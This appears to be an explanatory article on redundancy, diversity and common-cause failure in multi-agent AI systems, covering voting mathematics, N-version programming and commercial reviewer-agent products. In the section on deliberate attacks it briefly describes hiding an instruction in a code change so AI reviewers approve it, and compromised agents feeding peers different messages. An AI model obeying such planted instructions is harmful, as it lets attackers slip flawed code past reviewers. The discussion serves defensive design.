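# Diversity and redundancy in multi-agent AI systems: resilience, coordination and control

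## Redundancy and diversity in systems of AI agents

An AI agent is a language model, or a program built on one, that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A multi-agent system uses several agents for one job. AI companies released such products in 2025 and 2026, mainly because agents working in parallel can read and write more than a single agent can in the same time. Another reason is reliability, since if one agent makes a mistake or stops responding, another may still finish the job.

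In a common arrangement, an orchestrator, which can be an agent or an ordinary program, starts other agents, called its sub-agents, assigns their work and collects the results. Redundancy means having more agents able to do a job than the job needs, so that the job still gets done if some fail. It helps only to the extent that the agents fail on different occasions. Diversity means differences between agents that make them fail on different inputs. Two agents that write in different styles but overlook the same bug are not diverse in this sense.

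### Three reviewers for one software change

Suppose that whenever a programmer changes a website's login code, an orchestrator starts three sub-agents, asks each to look for bugs, and reports a bug if any of them finds it. Over a year, these changes contain 100 bugs, and a single sub-agent would miss 20 of them.

What the other two reviewers add depends on why the first one misses those 20 bugs. If each run has a one-in-five chance of overlooking any given bug, regardless of what the other runs find, all three overlook it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, and the team misses about one bug in the year. Three copies of one model with the same instructions can achieve this. But if all 20 bugs involve the login library, and the model is consistently wrong about how that library ends a user's session, each copy misses the same 20 and the team does too, at three times the price. A reviewer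 built on a different model will have its own weaknesses, but if they are different from the first model's, it can find bugs that any number of copies of the first would miss.

Real reviewers fall in between, missing some bugs every time and others occasionally. When several members fail for the same reason, as the copies do with the login library, engineers call it a common-cause failure.

A system is homogeneous if its agents share one base model (the trained language model before anyone adds instructions and tools) and heterogeneous if they use different ones. Agents in a homogeneous system can still differ. For example, the orchestrator could tell one copy to look for security holes and another to check how the change affects other files. Giving the copies different tasks helps catch bugs that a reviewer missed because it was checking something else, but does little to catch bugs that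 the model cannot recognise even when it examines the faulty code.

### From voting hardware to sub-agents

Engineers first used redundancy in computers to guard against hardware faults. Several copies of a circuit compute the same value, and a voter outputs the majority answer. This works well because parts tend to wear out or suffer interference at different times. Programs do not wear out, but if the code contains a mistake, every copy contains it, and the same input triggers it in all of them.

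In the 1970s researchers developed two ways of extending redundancy to software: the recovery block and N-version programming. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, aimed the recovery block at errors left over from a program's design, as well as occasional hardware malfunctions. The computer saves its state, runs one version of a routine and applies an acceptance test to the result. If the result fails, the computer restores the saved state and tries another version. In N-version programming, separate teams write versions of a program from the same specification, and all the versions run at once and vote at set points. *N-version programming*, a set of University of Washington lecture notes, traces this method to the replication of hardware.

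Avizienis, who helped develop N-version programming, thought it differed from recovery blocks mainly in how it decides whether to accept a result. N-version software uses a generic procedure that looks for agreement between two or more outputs. A recovery block tests a single output, so somebody has to write a suitable test for every service the program provides. The same trade-off applies to AI reviewers. Counting their verdicts requires no knowledge of the login code, but misses any mistake they share. A test that logs in and checks the session can catch a shared mistake if someone thinks to write it.

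Both methods depend on versions with different designs. *Data Diversity*, a later paper on fault-tolerant software, added that the input can vary too, since many faults appear only in special cases and a program can often express the same input in several equivalent forms. N-version programming relied on the assumption that separate teams would seldom make coinciding mistakes, but Ganssle recounts that an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson contradicted it.

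Producing three versions of a program used to require three teams, but with language models, a single instruction can create three copies of an agent. Copying is therefore the easiest form of redundancy. It suited hardware, but many of an agent's failures resemble design faults, which copies can share.

### Current systems and their base models

Many products that start sub-agents do so to divide work, not to add redundancy. The lead agent in Claude's Research feature plans a search and assigns parts of it to sub-agents, according to Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*. In the version Anthropic tested, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the sub-agents all ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4. This system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on Anthropic's internal research test. Anthropic attributes such gains mainly to the amount of text the agents process.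 Its multi-agent systems use about fifteen times as many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) as a chat. When early sub-agents duplicated one another's searches, Anthropic's engineers treated the overlap as a fault and wrote clearer instructions.

Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) contrasts systems in which an orchestrator splits a job among agents with xAI's Grok 4 Heavy and OpenAI's o3-pro, which start several instances on the same task. Only the same-task design has built-in redundancy, because each part of a split job may depend on a single agent.

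Anthropic also sells a system similar to the three reviewers, called Code Review, which it launched in March 2026 after running it on nearly all its own software changes. Anthropic's *Code Review* explains that several agents read a change in parallel, each looking for a different class of issue, and a further step checks their candidate bugs against how the code behaves. A review costs $15 to $25 on average and takes about 20 minutes. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of changes at the company that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54%, and that engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. Those marks measure false alarms, but judging whether the agents tend to miss the same bugs would also require knowing how many bugs all of them missed.

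The reviewers are Claude agents, and they also share any review instructions that a customer writes in a file named REVIEW.md. The service inserts the file's text into every agent's instructions with the highest priority, so one badly worded line about what to ignore can mislead them all. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user-defined sub-agent runs by default on the same model as the conversation that starts it. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* describes how to pick a different model, and presents choosing cheaper models as a way to control costs.

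Agent Swarm, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, works on a larger scale, with an orchestrator that directs up to 300 sub-agents. Moonshot AI trains the orchestrator to run the swarm but leaves the sub-agents unchanged. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* describes the product as powered by the Kimi K3 model, which suggests that all the agents share one base model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* advertised an earlier version as a team of experts "capable of holding contradictory viewpoints simultaneously". Its examples include sub-agents that review a product launch as an investor or a product manager would. These roles may well raise different concerns, but if the base model has a fact wrong, both sub-agents are likely to get it wrong.

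Rubber Duck, a reviewer inside GitHub's command-line coding agent, deliberately runs on a different model from the agent whose work it checks. This makes it less likely to share that agent's blind spots, according to GitHub's *About the rubber duck agent*. GitHub launched it in April 2026 with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 checking Claude models, and added Claude reviewers for GPT sessions in May (GitHub, 2026). On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of difficult coding problems from real projects, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the GPT reviewer closed 74.7% of the gap between Sonnet alone and the stronger Claude Opus 4.6. GitHub did not report results for Sonnet reviewed by a second Sonnet, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from using a different model and how much from having any reviewer.

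Rubber Duck only criticises the work of the main agent, which decides what to do with the advice. Model Council, a mode of Microsoft's Researcher agent, instead runs the same question through GPT and Claude agents at once, keeps both full reports and adds a summary.

### Four things a system may need to survive

Whether it matters that agents share a base model depends on the kinds of failure the system has to withstand. Random errors are the easiest to handle. Language models choose their words partly by chance, so an agent reviewing code may find a bug on one run and miss it on the next. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Australian research organisation Gradient Institute, notes that voting or averaging can correct individual errors of this kind. This works even with identical copies of a model,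 as long as their random errors are independent and, for voting, the right answer is the most common one.

Systematic errors recur whenever an agent receives the same sort of input. Reid and colleagues describe language models' abilities as "spiky", with strengths and weaknesses that persist from one attempt to the next and that a human colleague would not expect. In one of their invented examples, an agent that forecasts demand well reads "10.5K units" on a bar chart as "105K units", and the agents for purchasing, production and transport all act on the figure. If misreading such charts is a lasting weakness of the model, a second copy may make the same mistake and confirm the number. The system needs an agent that reads charts differently, or a check against last year's sales.

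A system can also lose an agent completely, through a crash, a broken connection or a search that never ends. An identical spare works here, and may even be preferable, since it can take over without any adjustment. Extra agents don't act as spares, however, if the system has to wait for all of them. In the version of Research described above, the lead agent waits for each set of sub-agents to finish, so one slow sub-agent can hold up everything. Spares also need to rely on separate services, because three reviewers that call the same provider will all stop if the provider has an outage. A shared budget can also stop every agent at once. When a customer reaches its monthly spending cap for Code Review, the service skips the review, however many agents would have taken part.

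Deliberate attacks are the hardest to withstand because the attacker chooses the input. An attacker might hide an instruction in the software change for AI reviewers to approve it. The attacker can test many wordings on a copy of the model, and one that works reliably there will probably work on all three identical reviewers. If the reviewers have different weaknesses, the attacker must find one text that fools them all, or several texts that fit into one change.

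Diversity does not protect against every kind of attack, though. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, distinguishes attackers who control outside content, an ordinary user's account, one or more of the agents, or shared components such as the orchestrator. An attacker who controls the orchestrator can discard three honest reviews, however different the reviewers are. A compromised agent may also tell different agents different things, which engineers class as a Byzantine fault.

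### Separate agents and repeated attempts inside one

Yang and colleagues define a multi-agent system as one with at least two separately addressable participants whose outputs can affect one another through messages, shared stored information, joint decisions or delegated actions. The login reviewers would meet this definition if they were three agents that exchanged comments, but not if they were a single reviewer that privately drafted three answers and returned the most frequent. A planner, critic and verifier run in sequence also fall outside the definition if every step stays within one participant. The number of models does not determine whether a system qualifies, since the participants may all run on one model and a single participant may use several internally.

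Both arrangements can average out random errors but remain vulnerable to weaknesses that all the attempts share. Messages between participants create more ways to fail. A reviewer that was right can change its judgment after reading a confident but mistaken comment, and an attacker who controls a reviewer can have it write such a comment on purpose. But an operator can give separate agents different permissions, or shut one down while the others keep running.

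To find out whether an exchange between agents caused a group's failure, Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the system with a version that lacks the connection in question. If the three reviewers still miss the session bug when none of them can see the others' comments, the exchange did not cause the failure.

### Monoculture

A monoculture is a population of systems so alike that one flaw affects most of them. Reid and colleagues list "monoculture collapse" as one of six ways multi-agent systems fail within a single organisation. They distinguish it from conformity, in which agents persuade one another to accept an error. In a monoculture, the problem comes from how the system was specified and exists before any agent sends a message.

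They illustrate it with an imagined fraud-detection system. Five agents monitor transactions, analyse patterns, score risk, check compliance and generate alerts, and all five are adapted from one base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model consistently misclassifies. Despite their different jobs, all five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. The fraud continues until human auditors notice it.

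Reid and colleagues consider it normal for agents to share a base model, since using several models costs more and is less convenient than maintaining one. Even models from different makers may share some errors, because they often learn from overlapping collections of web text and have similar training methods and architectures. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* later acknowledged that this concern was largely theoretical when Reid and colleagues' report came out in mid-2025, and cited newer measurements on more than 350 models as support for it.

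The failure is hard to notice because an operator who sees three approvals cannot tell from them alone whether the code is sound or the reviewers share a weakness. Gradient Institute suggests treating unanimous agreement on ambiguous or unfamiliar cases as a possible warning sign. However, good reviewers also agree on easy cases, so the warning will often be false, and the operator needs a check that does not rely on the same model. The institute recommends human review, rule-based checks and AI judges with a different training background. For the login change, a short test that signs in, lets the session expire and tries to use it again would expose the bug even if all three reviewers had approved the code.

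## How shared failures limit the gain from adding agents

Probability theory can put numbers on the benefit of redundancy. The simplest case is a team whose errors are completely unrelated.

### Majority votes with independent errors

The login reviewers raised an alarm if any of them found a bug. When each agent returns an answer instead, the system needs a rule for choosing one, and a common rule is to take the majority answer. Suppose three agents answer yes-or-no questions, each gets 10% of them wrong, and their errors are independent.

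If three agents each err 10% of the time, independently of one another, a majority vote is wrong when at least two of them err. There are three possible pairs, so exactly two err with probability 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 = 0.027. All three err with probability 0.1³ = 0.001. The vote is therefore wrong 2.8% of the time, compared with 10% for a single agent. With five agents, at least three have to err, which happens with probability 10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵, or about 0.86%. With seven agents, the error rate falls to about 0.27%.

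The French mathematician Condorcet published the general result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern statement of his theorem, which covers choices between two answers, one of them correct. The theorem assumes that voters err independently and that each has the same chance, above one half, of being right. Under these assumptions, as the number of voters grows (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties), the majority becomes more likely to be right, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

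Voting increases the error rate if the agents are usually wrong. When each agent is wrong on 60% of questions, a vote of three is wrong on 65%, a vote of five on 68% and a vote of 101 on about 98%. Voting does help agents that are only slightly better than a coin toss, but the error rate falls slowly as votes are added. If agents are right 55% of the time, about 1,400 votes are enough to reduce the error rate to 0.1%, according to a standard bound used in *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026).

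The one-half threshold applies to questions with two possible answers. Dietrich and Spiekermann's *Jury Theorems* describes an extension to several options, in which each voter only has to be more likely to pick the correct answer than any particular wrong one. If 40% of agents solve an arithmetic problem and the rest are spread over dozens of wrong answers, the correct answer still gets the most votes. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), a paper on groups of small language models, makes the same point about open-ended tasks. But if the other 60% in the arithmetic example all make the same mistake, their wrong answer wins.

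The gain from adding agents also depends on the voters being equally accurate. If two agents that err on 40% of questions, still independently, join the three with 10% error rates, the vote errs on 5.7% of questions instead of 2.8%, even though the new agents are better than chance. The error rate rises because the majority is now wrong whenever both weak agents and at least one strong agent err. Dietrich and Spiekermann note that if each new voter is much less competent than the existing ones, a very large group can be no more accurate than a coin toss.

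### Adding a common cause

Common-cause failures also affect human voters, even in a secret ballot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that jurors who vote in secret don't influence one another's votes, but they have all heard the same witnesses, so a convincing liar can mislead them all. For AI agents, the common cause might be an ambiguous instruction or an outdated web page that they all retrieve.

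Suppose that every agent fails on the same 2% of tasks, and that each agent errs on 10% of tasks overall. Each agent's other errors then make up 8% of all tasks, or about 8.2% of the remaining tasks. If errors on the remaining tasks are independent, a majority vote of three agents gets about 1.9% of them wrong. Its total error rate is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.019, or about 3.9%. The same calculation gives about 2.5% for a vote of five, and adding more agents can't bring the rate below 2%.

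Someone who tested the agents one at a time and assumed their failures were independent would expect the team of five to err on 0.86% of tasks, but the actual error rate would be almost three times as high. Adding more of the same agents can lower that rate by at most another half a percentage point. If the operator instead halves the shared failures, so that 1% of tasks defeat every agent, a vote of five errs on about 1.6% of tasks even though each agent is no more accurate than before. That is lower than the 2% error rate that would remain with an unlimited number of the original agents.

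A task can add to this floor on the team's error rate even if some agents get it right. Aksu considers interchangeable agents whose errors are independent once the shared circumstances are known. As such a team grows, its majority-vote error rate approaches the share of cases in which each agent is more likely to be wrong than right. On a type of task where each agent errs 60% of the time, a large team almost always fails, even though a single agent succeeds on 40% of attempts. If each agent errs only 40% of the time, a large team almost always succeeds. Shared difficulty that keeps each agent's error rate below 50% therefore slows the improvement from voting but does not add to the floor.

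Condorcet's two conditions, competence and independence, are therefore hard to meet together. Across all their tasks, agents may well be right more than half the time, but their errors are correlated. Looking only at tasks with the same shared circumstances can make the errors independent, but some of those circumstances will be misleading, and there the agents are usually wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann accept that voters are sometimes incompetent. They require only that a 70% chance of being right be at least as common as a 30% chance, and likewise for every other pair of chances that adds up to 100%. Under that condition larger groups still do better, but their reliability levels off below 100% if there are problems on which the voters do worse than chance.

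### The effective number of agents

Some systems average numbers instead of counting votes, for example when several agents forecast next month's sales. Let v be the variance of each agent's error, which measures how widely the error varies, and let r be the error correlation between any two agents. An r of 0 means that the errors are uncorrelated, and an r of 1 means that they rise and fall in step. The average of N forecasts then has an error variance of

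(v / N) × (1 + (N − 1)r).

The 1 in the second bracket comes from the agents' separate errors, and the (N − 1)r comes from what each agent's error has in common with those of the other N − 1. If the errors were independent, the variance would be v / N. The correlated team therefore reduces variance by as much as a smaller, independent team of

N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

agents. This is the effective number of agents. As N grows, it approaches 1/r and never exceeds it.

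*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured a correlation of roughly 0.68 between copies of the same small model. With r = 0.68, ten agents count as 10 / 7.12, or about 1.4, independent agents, and infinitely many count as about 1.5. Even at a modest r = 0.1, a thousand agents count as only about ten. *Cognitive Cells* puts the point where the gains level off at about 1/r agents. A team of that size has slightly more than half of the maximum effective number.

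The formula measures only how much an average varies. If every agent's forecasts are 20 units too high, their average will also be 20 units too high, even if its variance is small. The formula also doesn't directly give the error rate of a vote. *The Phases of Hierarchy* (McCaul, 2026) points out that averaging more independent inputs makes the mean more precise without shifting its expected value, while a majority rule turns a small lean in one direction into a decisive result.

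Two teams can have the same correlation between agents' errors but share failures in different ways. In the common-cause example, where 2% of tasks cause every agent to fail, the correlation between two agents' errors is about 0.18. A second, hypothetical team never errs on 62% of tasks, and on the other 38% each agent errs independently 26.5% of the time. As in the first team, each agent errs on about 10% of tasks overall, and the correlation is again about 0.18.

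| Agents voting | Independent errors | 2% of tasks defeat everyone | 38% of tasks are moderately hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% | 6.6% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 2.5% | 4.6% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Unlimited | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The effective number is almost the same for both correlated teams, and with unlimited members it lies between five and six. Yet the second team does worse than the first when the teams are small and better when they are large. Predicting a vote's error rate therefore also requires knowing how the errors are spread over the tasks.

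A common shortcut estimates a team's error rate by putting the effective number of agents into a bell-curve approximation of the vote count. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) gives the formula and labels it an approximation. For a team of unlimited size facing the 2% common cause, the formula predicts an error rate of about 0.1%, a twentieth of the true rate, because a bell curve cannot represent a small group of tasks on which every agent fails.

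Other models of the shared influence give different error floors. In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), the agents all succeed or fail together with probability r and otherwise err independently. For agents that are usually right, the floor is r times a single agent's error rate, or 1.8% in this example. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) assumes that shared and private influences both follow bell curves. If each agent is right 80% of the time, a majority vote among an unlimited number of agents still has between 21% and 90% of a single agent's error rate, across most of the range of correlations found between openly available models from different families.

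### Uneven difficulty makes separate versions fail together

Engineers met this problem when they tried to predict the reliability of N-version programs. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) described the chance of a shared failure for each input, because they doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture how that chance varies between inputs.

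Their model starts from all the programs that developers might write for a given specification. For each input x, let θ(x) be the proportion of those programs that fail on it. Commissioning a version amounts to drawing a program at random. Two versions drawn separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)², so on any one input they fail independently. But users supply many different inputs, and the overall probability that both versions fail is the average of θ² over all of them:

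average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

If the two versions failed independently, only the first term on the right would remain. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs that can arise are equally difficult. Otherwise, the versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams never spoke to each other.

Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with coins. Each of two coins lands tails with probability 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally common, each coin lands tails half the time, but both do so with probability 0.5 × 0.4² + 0.5 × 0.6² = 0.26 instead of 0.25. The probability is higher because the same condition affects both coins, even though neither coin affects the other.

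The gap is much wider when a few inputs cause most of the failures. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives a hypothetical example in which every version handles the same 99% of inputs correctly and the remaining 1% vary in difficulty. A single version fails on 0.58% of inputs. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on 0.0034% of inputs, but in the model they both fail on 0.37%, about a hundred times as many. When one version fails, the other has a 64% chance of failing too, because the first failure is evidence that the input is hard.

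Redundancy can still be worthwhile when versions share failures. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's hypothetical cases, a majority vote among five versions cuts the failure rate about a hundredfold, but if the versions failed independently, the reduction would be more than a hundred thousandfold. Reaching a target of one failure in a billion takes seventeen versions, instead of the five that would be enough under independence.

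In another of Eckhardt and Lee's cases, seven versions work best, and adding more makes the system worse. This can happen when some inputs defeat more than half of the possible programs. The first few versions remove most of the errors on easier inputs. After that, more versions mainly turn occasional successes on the hardest inputs into failures. Eckhardt and Lee show that a majority vote is on average at least as good as a single version if difficulty levels below one half are at least as common as the matching levels above it. Dietrich and Spiekermann require essentially the same condition for voters.

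The model fits copies of an AI agent closely. Each run is a random draw from what the agent might do, and θ(x) is the chance that a run fails on task x. Littlewood and colleagues thought it unlikely that anyone could estimate θ(x) for a new software project, since this would take many separately developed programs. For an AI agent, an operator can estimate it by running the agent on the same test task a hundred times and counting the failures, provided there is a reliable way to recognise them. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues applied the framework to large pools of programs written by language models in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026). Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), and the agents' programs also failed together more often than they would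 if their failures were independent.

### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee assume that all the versions come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allow each version to come from a different development method, such as another programming language or testing procedure. Inputs that are hard for method A may then be easy for method B. If θ_A and θ_B are the two difficulty functions, a version from each method fails on the same randomly chosen input with probability

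(average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B.

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. A negative covariance makes joint failures rarer than they would be if the two methods failed independently.

Suppose half the bugs in a codebase involve sessions and half involve database queries. Reviewer A misses 18% of the session bugs and 2% of the query bugs, and reviewer B does the reverse, so each misses 10% overall. If misses within each type are independent, two copies of A both miss 1.64% of all bugs, compared with 1% if their misses were independent across all bugs. A and B both miss 0.18 × 0.02, or 0.36%.

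Using different methods can help even when the covariance is positive. The joint failure rate of an A–B pair is never higher than the average of the rates for an A–A pair and a B–B pair. It is lower than that average by half the mean of (θ_A − θ_B)², which cannot be negative. So if A–A and B–B pairs fail about equally often, an A–B pair is at least as good as either. Littlewood and colleagues think it reasonable to expect some difference between any two methods, but they see no justification for assuming a negative covariance in a real project without measuring it.

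The same reasoning applies when one agent checks another's work. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, replaces the two difficulty functions with the chance that a builder introduces a flaw and the chance that a checker misses it. This suggests testing a pair by dividing the checker's miss rate on the builder's own flaws by its miss rate on flaws planted independently. A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means the checker is especially likely to miss the kinds of flaws the builder introduces. The result applies only to that pair, so the checker may need retesting when the builder changes.

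The benefit of mixing methods is clearest in systems that fail only when every member fails, such as reviewers who raise an alarm if any of them finds a bug. Littlewood and Miller showed that, other things being equal, spreading the members as evenly as possible over the available methods is best in these systems. Five members using three methods would be split two, two and one. They found no such simple rule for a majority vote of three, where a mixed team can do worse than a uniform one.

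Suppose three agents each fail on a fixed 10% of yes-or-no tasks. Agents A and B both fail on one 5% of tasks, B and C on another 5%, and A and C on a third. All three never fail on the same task, so the team is excellent if one correct alarm is enough. But a majority vote gets 15% of tasks wrong, while three copies of A would get only 10% wrong. The mixed team's members are just as accurate and their errors are less correlated, but this overlap does the most harm to a vote because each failure is shared by exactly two agents, just enough to outvote the third.

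### Disagreement and the cost of weaker members

When several agents estimate a number, the squared error of their average equals the average of their squared errors minus their disagreement. Disagreement here means the average squared distance of their estimates from the team's average. Machine-learning researchers call this identity the ambiguity decomposition. It holds exactly for any set of estimates, whether or not their errors are independent.

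Suppose the true demand for a product is 100 units and two agents forecast 90 and 120. Their squared errors are 100 and 400, which average 250. The team's forecast is the average of the two, 105. Each agent is 15 units away from it, so the disagreement is 15² = 225. The team's squared error is therefore 250 − 225 = 25, the square of its 5-unit error. Averaging cancelled most of the error because the two agents erred in opposite directions.

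Greater disagreement reduces the team's error if the members' average error stays the same, but replacing a member usually changes both. If a less accurate agent that forecasts 160 replaces the second one, disagreement rises from 225 to 1,225, but the average squared error rises further, from 250 to 1,850. The team's squared error is then 625, compared with 100 for the agent that forecast 90 on its own.

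Adding a weaker agent can make a combined forecast worse. Suppose two agents have no systematic bias and their forecasts count equally. If their errors are uncorrelated, the average beats the better agent alone only if the weaker agent's error variance is less than three times the better agent's. At a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.7 times. Giving the weaker agent less weight relaxes these limits, but the operator then needs a fair idea of how good each agent is.

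Littlewood and colleagues describe the same trade-off for pairs of programs, where a pair fails only when both programs fail. Even if method B has very different weaknesses from method A, it may be so unreliable that an A–B pair fails more often than two versions made with A. But two methods that are each worse than A can produce a better pair than two versions made with A, if their weaknesses differ enough.

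## Ways of making agents differ

A good second agent is about as accurate as the first but has different weaknesses. Designers can try six main ways of getting one, from running the same agent again, which costs the least, to training a new model, which costs the most.

| What varies | Shared failures it can remove | Failures it leaves | Main costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling randomness | Occasional slips | Anything the model usually gets wrong | Extra runs |
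| Prompt or role | Oversights caused by one wording or one focus | Gaps in the base model's knowledge and skills | Writing and testing prompts |
| Tools and information | A faulty tool or outdated document that every agent relies on | Misreadings of correct information | More services to run and secure |
| Surrounding software | Bugs in the program that runs the agents | The model's own mistakes | Building and maintaining several programs |
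| Training data and objective | Habits and gaps from one round of training | Weaknesses from any earlier training the agents share | Data, computing power and retesting |
| Base model | Weaknesses of one model | Errors that several developers' models have in common | Several suppliers, and often a weaker second agent |

Repeated runs differ because the program running a language model draws each token at random, using the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how often the program draws unlikely tokens. A higher temperature gives more varied reviews but also more mistakes, and it can't supply knowledge the model lacks.

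Prompts can give copies of a model different tasks, such as looking for security holes, or have them reason in different languages. The 2026 paper *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* found that a model's answers varied more when it reasoned in a mix of languages than in English alone. But if the model is wrong about a login library, all its copies may well make the same mistake, whatever their task or language.

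Agents can also work from different information. One reviewer might read the code, a second might run a login test that exposes the session bug, and a third might search reports of past bugs. But if each agent holds information the others lack, losing an agent also means losing that information.

The software around a model, often called a harness, selects the model's input, runs its tool calls and passes on its output. If a harness cuts off the end of long files, every reviewer that uses it will miss bugs there, whichever model the reviewer runs on, but a reviewer with a different harness might catch them.

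Developers can train copies of one base model on different data, such as security reports for one reviewer and database failures for another. They can also give the copies different objectives, for example by rewarding one reviewer for finding as many bugs as possible and another for avoiding false alarms. Even models trained from scratch with the same recipe can be vulnerable to different attacks, according to *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026).

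Switching to another base model usually changes the training data, training methods and architecture. In experiments with AI-written programs, the choice of model mattered more than the programming language or the prompt.

### An experiment with personas and mixed models

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) varied agents' prompts and base models, separately and together, in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*. They used three small open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, science, formal logic, medicine, common misconceptions and everyday reasoning. Teams of 2, 4, 8, 12 or 16 agents either voted once or debated for four rounds. The researchers varied the prompts by giving agents personas, such as an expert mathematician or a careful logician.

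The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the seven benchmarks.

| Team | Vote, 2 agents | Vote, 16 agents | Debate, 2 agents | Debate, 16 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same prompt | 64.4 | 71.2 | 64.0 | 66.3 |
| Same model, different personas | 67.5 | 72.7 | 59.6 | 65.9 |
| Different models, same prompt | 68.1 | 73.7 | 64.6 | 70.8 |
| Different models and personas | 72.5 | 78.3 | 67.9 | 76.2 |

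Two agents with different models and personas did slightly better on average than sixteen identical ones, whether the agents voted or debated. But the pair beat the sixteen on only four of the seven benchmarks when voting and on five when debating.

Personas alone raised accuracy in votes by 1.5 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on team size. In debates, they lowered accuracy at four of the five team sizes. Debate can erase variety as agents adopt one another's answers, but that would not explain why personas made some teams less accurate. Personas helped more when the models also differed, adding about five points for teams of sixteen in both votes and debates.

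The comparison between two agents and sixteen favours the mixed team because the same-model figures average three runs, one for each model. The weaker models lower that average, but a designer would normally use only the best one. Yang and colleagues also report results for each model on the formal-logic benchmark. When eight agents with personas debated, the mixed team got 53.2% right and the best single-model team got 38.9%. When they voted, however, the mixed team was ahead of the best single-model team at three team sizes and behind at two, and the gap was never more than four points.

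### Effective channels

Yang and colleagues explain the benefit of variety using information theory, which measures how much evidence reduces uncertainty. They define an effective channel as one independent source of evidence about the answer. Two agents provide two channels if they reason differently, but only one if their reasoning is nearly the same.

Suppose that finding the answer requires several pieces of evidence, and that each channel has probability a of revealing any given piece. A piece stays hidden only if every channel misses it. With K channels, this happens with probability (1 − a)^K. On average, the share of the original uncertainty that remains is therefore at most

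(1 − a)^K.

If a is 0.3, at most 49% of the uncertainty remains with two channels, 24% with four and about 6% with eight. Sixteen agents with reasoning so similar that they amount to two channels would still leave up to 49%. Each extra channel removes less uncertainty than the one before, which fits the pattern of large early gains followed by smaller ones.

The bound depends on strong assumptions. The pieces of evidence must be independent of one another, settle the answer completely when taken together, and contain no more uncertainty than the answer itself. Every channel must also have the same chance of revealing each piece, independently of the other channels. These assumptions, which Yang and colleagues describe as idealised, rule out cases like the 2% of tasks that defeated every agent in the previous section, where extra agents of the same kind add nothing. The bound also describes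 the evidence in the agents' answers, and the team may not use that evidence well. If one agent in five finds a valid proof, for example, the other four can still outvote it.

Calculating K requires knowing the correct answers, so the researchers estimate it from the text of the agents' reasoning. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, and similar texts get similar vectors. The estimate, K\*, is 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction and equals the number of agents if the vectors are as different as possible. When agents voted on science questions, K\* rose from 1.20 for identical agents to 1.52 for agents with different models and personas, and accuracy rose from 81.3% to 87.5%.

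K\* differs from the effective number of agents in the previous section, which depends on how errors correlate. A team can have a high K\* because its members make many different mistakes. In a statistical model of accuracy, the size and type of team explained about 6% of the variation, and adding K\* raised this to 21%. Counting only the reasoning of correct agents raised it to 39%. However, this version of K\* requires an answer key, and it can't exceed the number of correct agents, so it may rise partly because accuracy does.

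The three models were already old and weak by the standards of 2026, and it is unclear how far the results apply to current ones. A smaller test used two OpenAI models on formal logic. Personas improved GPT-4.1 mini's voting accuracy by about six points on average, but in debate sixteen agents with personas did worse than two. GPT-5 mini appeared to gain about 40 points, but the baseline is suspect because two identical agents voting got every question wrong. Guessing would do better on a multiple-choice test, so the system may have mishandled the answers. Yang and colleagues list tool access as another source of variety but did not test it, and none of the benchmarks involved long tasks.

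### When repeating the best model works better

Some earlier research had seemed to favour mixing models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, arranged several models in layers, with each model reading all the answers from the previous layer before writing its own. Using only open models, their system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, compared with 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni. The score reflects how often a GPT-4-based judge prefers a system's answers to reference answers.

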